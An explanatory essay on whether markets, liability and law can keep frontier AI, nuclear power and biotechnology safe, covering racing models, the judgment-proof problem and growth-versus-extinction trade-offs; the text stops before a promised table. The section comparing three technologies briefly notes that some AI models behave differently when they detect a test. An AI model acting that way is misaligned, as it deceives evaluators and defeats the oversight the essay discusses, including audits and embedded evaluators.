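# Can a Society's Incentives Keep Pace with AGI, Nuclear Power and Biotechnology?

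## What does it mean for incentives to keep pace with a technology?

Nuclear power, biotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are transformative technologies, meaning they can change the economy, security or survival of a whole society. People often worry that all three reward whoever moves first, while everyone shares the damage from a failure. Many conclude that competition, uncounted harms and slow institutions prevent careful governance of these technologies. Some make a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argue that the design of present institutions makes them unfit to govern AGI, and that trying harder would not help.

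An incentive structure is the set of rewards and penalties that markets, laws, rivals and voters attach to an actor's choices. A flat fare per trip gives a taxi driver a reason to hurry that an hourly wage does not. Economists tend to trace these rewards and penalties back to institutions. In his Nobel lecture, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) said that institutions "form the incentive structure of a society". In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, he described institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", the constraints that people devise for dealing with one another. These include liability law and a journal's refusal to print unsafe research. People made these rules and can change them, so it makes sense to ask whether they do so fast enough.

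### Externalities and collective action

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action causes for people other than the one who acts. For example, a driver who joins a crowded motorway slows every car behind. Because drivers don't bear the delay they cause others, too many join.

A collective-action problem arises when each member of a group makes the best choice for himself and the group ends up worse off. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* takes its example from ice hockey. It starts with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why professional players didn't wear helmets, even after a stick had injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green. Some players were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet players almost always favour a rule requiring everyone to wear one when they vote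 by secret ballot, according to a column in the *Taipei Times* (2005).

Playing hockey without helmets is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Similarly, at a concert where everyone is standing, nobody sees better by sitting down. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the people in it. The players can get out through a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once, because then nobody gives up an edge by complying. *Newsweek* expected helmets to spread only through such a rule or through fear after more injuries like Green's.

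The helmet case is easy because a player who goes without a helmet risks his own head, which gives him good reason to vote for the rule. If most of the injuries fell on spectators, the players might be happy with no rule. Competition and externalities are different problems, and solving one can leave the other unsolved.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes both problems worse. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. As he put it, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later the harms are clear, but by then firms, workers, buildings and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

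Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars quote the dilemma far more often than they use the rest of the book. That is a pity, because Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes. He wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could undo, rather than rely on better forecasts. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little. Many small units are better than a few huge ones for the same reason.

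He also listed the signs of a technology that will resist correction: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, the US space shuttle and big irrigation schemes. He counted competition among the obstacles to correction. Genus and Stirling explain that when firms or states compete hard along one path, they focus on perfecting it and stop looking at alternatives.

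*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI that is close to Collingridge's. As in his dilemma, waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed to serious harm. But acting too early can also entrench a rule that doesn't work, because rules, like technologies, can become hard to change.

### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma concerns what people know and when, so it would exist even if parliaments acted instantly. The pacing problem, by contrast, is about speed. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

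Marchant develops this argument in the chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argues that technology is accelerating while law is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked, agencies delayed by procedure and courts moving very slowly. He expects obsolete rules to keep governing some problems and other problems to get no meaningful oversight.

Technology can make rules obsolete. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and that traffic law in many states makes it a crime to leave a car unattended. Both rules are awkward for machines that steer themselves. More recently, some current rules use the amount of computing that went into training an AI model to decide whether it needs extra risk management. Developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computing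 while it works on an answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that a threshold on training may miss this improvement.

One of Marchant's own examples, from *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), fits the theory less well. The US Congress tied clean-air requirements to an ozone standard and made no allowance for changes in that standard, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. The problem came from the way Congress wrote the law, not from a technology that advanced too quickly, and anyone who read the whole statute could have foreseen it.

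Marchant gives nanotechnology as an example of missing oversight. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he recalls that some people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only binding law would do, yet the United States still had no binding law specific to the field. He proposes "soft law": guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly but that institutions can write quickly. Stem cell researchers follow such standards because the top journals won't publish their work otherwise. But he and a colleague found that about two-thirds of the 634 AI soft-law programmes they examined had no public mechanism for making sure that the programme delivered what it promised. Marchant adds that guidelines work best when organisations benefit from following them, and that AI companies would sometimes have to follow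 them at the expense of profit, a problem that writing rules faster does not solve.

Scholars disagree about whether a gap between technology and law is a problem. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of torts, contracts and crimes already covers new technologies, and that statutes written for a particular technology turn out brittle and protect companies that are already large. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that general principles will not suffice for AI because it is opaque, acts autonomously and creates risks across whole systems. A missing statute, such as the one for nanotechnology, matters only if existing law fails to address some real danger.

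### Three technologies

With nuclear power, biotechnology and advanced AI, success can pay the builder very well, failure can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and the builders usually understand the danger better than their overseers do. The three differ in who builds them, what they physically require and how their failures appear. Governments created nuclear technology, and states or closely supervised utilities run most reactors. Biotechnology is spread across thousands of university laboratories and companies. The most capable AI comes from a small number of companies, known as frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and report that the United States produced 64.5% of notable models in 2024 and China 24.2%. A reactor needs nuclear fuel and a large, visible site, while much of biology needs only a modest laboratory,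 and its products can copy themselves. Training a frontier model takes vast numbers of chips, but the finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can duplicate. A reactor accident happens at a particular place and time, and instruments detect the radiation. A pathogen that escapes a laboratory may surface weeks later and look like a natural outbreak. An AI failure can be even harder to see, because some models behave differently when they detect a test, and because investigators struggle to trace a harm to any one design choice. A method of control that worked for reactors may therefore not work in the other two fields.

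### Four claims in one

The claim that incentives cannot keep pace combines four claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. For example, a company with no rivals can still take risks with other people's safety, and a delay in making rules may do little harm if courts already make careless companies pay damages.

**Rivals race at the expense of safety.** Developers are racing when they sacrifice safety to go faster because a rival might arrive first. Game theorists have built models of why even frightened developers might do this. Speed alone isn't evidence of racing, since developers also hurry because customers are waiting. Better evidence would be a company that shortens its tests or drops a safeguard when a competitor announces a release. A company that holds back a finished product while rivals gain ground would count against the claim, and so would rivals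 who agree on a limit and keep to it. Bengio and colleagues write only that firms investing heavily in safety "may face competitive disadvantages", so whether firms actually cut corners has to be checked against what they have done.

**Developers keep the gains while others carry the risk.** The evidence to look for is a developer skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, because someone else would suffer the harm. Economists' models of optimal risk make this comparison exact. The claim would be stronger if damages were too large for a company to pay, or if victims could not prove which company hurt them. It would be weaker if lawsuits, insurance premiums, lost customers or fear of disaster made developers take most of the harm into account. The law on AI is unsettled. Victims can sue under existing law, but responsibility is spread over model developers, application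 builders and users.

Rules arrive too late if, before they take effect, a technology does damage that people had good grounds to expect and that a feasible rule would have prevented. The number of years between a technology's arrival and the first statute about it is a poor test. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that people misread this gap, because a government that waits learns something and avoids locking in a mistake. An article in Lawfare goes further and holds that policymakers err by haste far more often than by delay. One expert in the European survey *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) thought that regulation necessarily lags, but still called the complaint "an old argument and not universally true". The delay did no harm if existing law or informal standards kept the damage low, or if the early proposals would have targeted the wrong danger.

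**Institutions are unfit by structure.** An institution is structurally unfit if it fails because of its design, so that more effort or better staff would not fix it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the pacing problem as a "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up, which assumes what needs to be shown. Evidence for it would be the same failure in several countries, by the same mechanism, in bodies with enough money, talent and political support. An ordinary agency that caught up once it had a budget and a mandate would be strong evidence against it. A competent redraft would have fixed the ozone statute, so its failure was not structural, though some critics see it that way.

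People who accept the structural claim can still disagree about whether it calls for more regulation. Dickinson thinks lawmaking is slow, poorly informed and prone to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies to the courts. Someone who fears a catastrophe that no court could compensate for can agree with all his criticisms of lawmaking and want new institutions instead.

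### A standard for keeping pace

*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* points out that there is no agreed definition of adequate regulation. Without one, people disagree about whether a delay is negligent or a new rule is an overreaction. A usable standard is that incentives keep pace with a technology when they hold its risk near the level a society would choose if it counted all the costs and benefits, including those that fall on bystanders.

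That level is rarely zero. Suppose six more months of testing would cost a society $1 billion in delayed benefits, and the accident it fears would cost $1 trillion. If the tests cut the chance of the accident by 0.5 percentage points, they save an expected $5 billion, and the society should wait. If they cut it by 0.05 percentage points, they save an expected $500 million and aren't worth the delay.

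A society's rules can be too lax or too strict. Patients who die waiting for a safe drug count as much as patients killed by an unsafe one, though they are harder to identify. Dickinson gives a smaller example of a rule that was too strict. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, shut off its service in the state.

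The standard has weaknesses. There is no established probability of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying a probability by a dollar figure is unconvincing when everyone might die. People also disagree about whose interests to count. A government that counts only its own citizens will accept more risk to foreigners than one that counts everyone, and future generations have no vote in either case. The standard therefore cannot produce a number for the hardest cases, but it can still identify large failures, such as a developer skipping a cheap safeguard it knew about or a ban blocking great benefits to prevent a trivial harm.

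## Why would developers who fear a disaster still race?

A developer that skips a safeguard may fully understand the danger. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

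Theirs is one of several models in which people race despite fearing the outcome. The models differ on whether extra competitors make the race worse and whether developers should know how far along their rivals are.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model that most of the later work cites. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

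A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on precautions. When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping because differences in skill far outweigh differences in precautions.

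Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the truth, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, we can consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

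The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected benefit of the cut is εse/μ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by ε. That matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

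If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose total safety and there is no risk of disaster. Otherwise the risk is 1 − μ/(en).

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 1/5, and the risk is 80%. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so it worries less about the danger of its own AI, but it benefits as much as before from reducing safety. In the two-team race, each team expects a score of 0.25, although each would expect 0.5 if both chose total safety. But if both did, either could gain by reducing its safety slightly. If the two teams are less hostile to each other, with e = 0.5, they both choose total safety and the risk is zero.

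The surprising part of the model is how information affects risk. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives s = 1 and no risk if neither team knows its own capability or the other's.

If each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster rises to 33%. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3.

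If all the teams know everything about each other, the risk of disaster is 42%. The leader's level of safety can't exceed the size of its lead, because if it did, the second team would gain by taking fewer precautions than the leader. A leader who is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

In the model, extra teams and extra information do not always increase the risk. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive for this case gives a 3% risk of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

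### Racing for a prize with negative value

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams never expect to lose by building the AI, since their worst possible score is zero. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the one that does it.

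Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of bringing its builder a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of bringing everyone a loss of 200. Building it is worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average, so a firm with no rivals wouldn't build it. But if a rival builds it first, the firm gets no gain and still has a 40% chance of losing 200, which is worth −80. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the firm therefore prefers building AGI itself (−20) to letting the rival build it first (−80).

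This would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals. The model shows that such requests can be sincere, but it can't show which ones are, since a company that wanted to keep out smaller competitors might ask for the same rules.

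The effect of restricting computing power also depends on whether the market has more firms than the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded market, but safer in a market with few firms, because those firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Limiting computing power when there are few firms could therefore make AGI more dangerous.

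Having fewer companies may not always be safer. Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists, reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025). In his model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. The effect of the number of competitors depends on details of the race that nobody has measured for AI.

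### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

A company in these models has two reasons to go too fast. It wants to beat its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate these reasons. The paper models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, instead of one in three.

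Slowing down helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan asks how much another month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which roughly equals the probability of catastrophe when risks are small. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because the only drawback of waiting is that the payoff comes a month later.

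A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, 7.5% a month, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, one half. With three labs, Nr is 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, 33 times what the common rule requires.

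| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
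| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Ending the contest, so that speed no longer affected the prize, would cut the risk from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91%. But if each lab first had to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and ending the contest would then remove only 39% of the 69 points. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates is three times as willing to take risks for the prize.

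Gan presents these figures as illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgment. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that share. His results therefore show how strong the contest would have to be for labs facing such a danger to go that fast, but they can't be evidence that real labs are racing.

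The conclusion about the prize weakens if the danger is smaller. With a 25% risk at full speed, ending the contest closes 69% of the gap if that change is made first and 20% if it is made second, an average of 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the uncounted hazard would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, according to Gan, but the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

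69 months is not the pace a society should choose either. The common rule almost halts capability research in order to maximise the labs' payoffs. Gan leaves out what customers would gain from better models and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone except the labs.

A lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs adopts the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a rule for all three would bring.

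Gan's most surprising result is that open publication could slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would gain nothing by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so each lab would bear all the hazard it added. Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of this: labs publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The only catastrophe in his model is a loss of control over AI, so it omits the risk that a published finding might help someone who wants to do harm.

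Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from hurrying as before. Audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would respond by using 75% for capability research. With the same safety share, a common rule would reduce the risk to 4.1%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits themselves would work, so they might reduce risk less if they were poor, or more if they caught a dangerous model in time.

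### Seeing what rivals do

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to one another, whereas real companies watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. The firms are in no danger while the more advanced one stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

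If that chance is low, the firms race, and they earn more than they would by keeping to the pace of safety research ("pacing"). If it is high, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms prefer pacing. This makes the situation a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

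The firms can still get stuck racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. The loss is only 1.5%, but that is enough to keep it racing. If safety research has already fallen far behind, a leader that would otherwise have waited races instead, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

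Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so rivals may notice a firm's progress only after a lag. Suppose firms keep to the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed, and the lag is six months. A firm that cheats can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who track a company's unreleased models from within. But racing by all firms remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so evaluators would make restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

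More transparency doesn't always help, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can't restart, and each suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, quicker detection can at first make matters worse. Each firm would rather see proof that the other has stopped than stop first, and it loses less by waiting when that proof would arrive sooner. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes quicker still.

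This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because they consider a different kind of information. The teams in their model learn how talented a rival is but can't respond to what it does, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is doing and can retaliate. The second kind of information seems more relevant to companies that follow one another's releases month by month.

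### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behave in a technology race, rather than the calculating players assumed in models. The researchers recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company in the race. Their regressions cover 338 people in 172 pairs.

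In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps, and the unsafe move also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

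Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people were more likely to make an unsafe move when their rival had just made one. The estimates imply that when the race was level and a player's own last move was safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80% to 90%. The pattern held up well across different versions of the analysis (p between 0.001 and 0.002).

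The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safely, the one who was behind took more risk, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates instead suggest that those in front took more risk.

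These patterns emerged after the planned tests had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. Even a successful repeat would leave the main question open. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the AI disaster people fear would hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the imitation as cause and effect, because a player's last move depends on everything that came before it.

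### What would reverse the result

The models all assume that safety work slows developers down, or at least uses resources that would otherwise speed them up. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes this as an inherent trade-off between safety and performance, though it may not be inherent. Customers may refuse to use an AI agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so fixing those faults makes the product both safer and better.

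If precautions slowed the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model by only half as much, the equilibrium would become s = 2μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk would fall from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. If precautions made a team faster, every team would choose total safety and there would be no dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

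Customers mainly pay for the kinds of safety they notice, and they may never notice the effect of a precaution against a rare loss of control over AI. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable every year and still discourage spending to reduce the worst risks.

Racing in these models also depends on a valuable prize for arriving early. If customers could easily switch to whichever AI model was best that month, a head start would be worth less. When Gan halves the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, the three racing labs take 29 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. His labs also earn nothing from customers along the way. Adding that revenue could slow them, because serving customers uses the same chips as research, or speed them up, because better AI attracts more customers.

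Real developers disagree about the danger, though most of these models assume that everyone agrees. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, so a single developer who thinks the risk is negligible might determine how fast frightened developers move. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do agree about the danger, and they care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Convincing evidence of a serious danger could slow such firms without any law, but evidence that the danger was moderate might speed them up, even if the remaining risk was far more than the public would accept.

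## Do developers take more risk than society would choose?

A company with no rivals can still go too fast, because it keeps the profit from a dangerous project while other people bear most of the risk. Critics call this privatising the gains and socialising the risks. We can compare what the company would choose with what everyone affected would choose together to see how much this matters.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion expects a $5 billion profit from a project with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and it goes ahead. Society's expected loss is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which is four times the profit.

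The company could halve the risk by spending $1 billion on precautions. That would save society an expected $10 billion, ten times the cost. But it would save the company only $50 million, so the company declines.

### Too poor to pay

A court could order the company to pay for all the harm, but it could collect at most $10 billion. The company is judgment-proof, meaning it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause, so liability beyond what it can pay doesn't deter it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell worked out how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

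In Shavell's model, spending x on care reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause a loss L. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the company must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. But if its assets y are smaller than L, a risk-neutral company minimises x + p(x)y instead. In the example, y is $10 billion and L is $2 trillion, so the company counts only half a cent of every dollar of harm. It would need $200 billion in assets for the $1 billion precaution to pay for itself.

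Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, more than the company could pay, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on making it safe. Some governments have also capped by law what nuclear operators owe, which has a similar effect.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, which gives it a stronger reason to take precautions. If courts required the $1 billion precaution, companies would take it once they were worth $100 billion, rather than $200 billion. But a careful company pays for none of the remaining harm, so it may go ahead with a project that is too dangerous no matter how carefully it is run. MacMinn (2002) points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the advantage of negligence also depends on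 Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money.

If insurance is compulsory and the premium equals the expected harm, the electricity company will build the plant only when the benefits justify the risk. But insurers also need to see how careful their customers are. Shavell notes that they can more easily check whether a company has installed a safety device than how well it trains its operators. If they can't see the training, a fully insured company has less reason to pay for it than an uninsured one, which risks its own assets. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets has a different drawback, which Shavell (2005) discusses in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. It can shut out small firms whose activities are worthwhile.

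Some AI developers belong to corporations worth trillions of dollars, but even they might be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster, and so might have too little reason to take the precaution. Much of a company's market value consists of expected future profits, which could vanish in the same disaster that made it liable. The company would also face no lawsuits if the disaster killed everyone.

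Liability can still work well for harms that a company can pay for. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, making companies pay after harm occurs works better than restricting a technology in advance. This may not hold for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets (the judgment-proof problem).

### Users gain too

So far the example includes the harm to outsiders but none of the benefits. Suppose the project is also worth $25 billion to users beyond what they pay for it. The table shows the expected net gain from each choice, in billions of dollars.

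| Choice | Company | Society, ignoring users' gains | Society, including users' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without the precaution | 4.9 | −15 | 10 |
| Go ahead with the precaution | 3.95 | −6 | 19 |

If we count users' gains, society would choose to go ahead with the project, but with the precaution that the company still refuses to take. Imposing risks on other people therefore isn't enough reason for a company to stop, because it may also give other people even larger benefits.

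Innovators usually do give away most of the value they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises a 2004 working paper in which William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated how much they keep. He considered a company that finds a cheaper way to make something. Its price would stay the same if it could keep the whole benefit, and would fall by as much as its costs if it could keep nothing.

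Nordhaus estimated where companies fall between these extremes using data on productivity and profits in US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept much of the value they created, profits should have risen sharply as productivity grew. He concluded that they initially captured about 7% of an innovation's value, and that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. Over an innovation's life they kept about 2.2%, and most of the rest went to consumers. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the analysis to individual industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

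If AI companies also kept 2.2% of the total benefit, a $5 billion profit would imply a benefit of about $227 billion. Society would then accept up to an 11% chance of the $2 trillion harm. The company would accept up to 50%, because it would be risking $10 billion to make $5 billion.

A company is too willing to go ahead if the share of the benefit it keeps is larger than the share of the harm it pays for. Here it keeps 2.2% of the benefit and pays for 0.5% of the harm. If the possible harm were $100 billion instead, the company would pay for 10% of it and would turn down some projects that society would want. The same company can therefore be too cautious about ordinary accidents but reckless about catastrophes.

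Precautions are different because the company pays their full cost. If it doesn't pay for all the harm, it will skip some worthwhile precautions no matter how much users gain, unless customers reward it for taking them.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of innovations, and AI companies could keep a larger or smaller share of the value they create. A company that dominated the market might keep much more than 2.2%. But NBER's summary suggests that the dot-com bubble may have grown partly because investors overestimated the share of an innovation's value that companies could keep.

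### How much danger is growth worth?

A disaster that could kill everyone is hard to value in dollars. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead weighs faster growth against the value of people's lives. In his first model, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10%, about five times the usual US growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of human extinction.

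Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. A 1% chance of losing that year therefore costs about 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption, and society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If the annual risk were 2%, the cost would be 12%, and society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

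How long society should use the AI depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ = 1, every doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ = 2, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve people's lives. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

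In Jones's second model, society takes a single gamble. If it succeeds, either growth rises from 2% to 10% a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite. Jones also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

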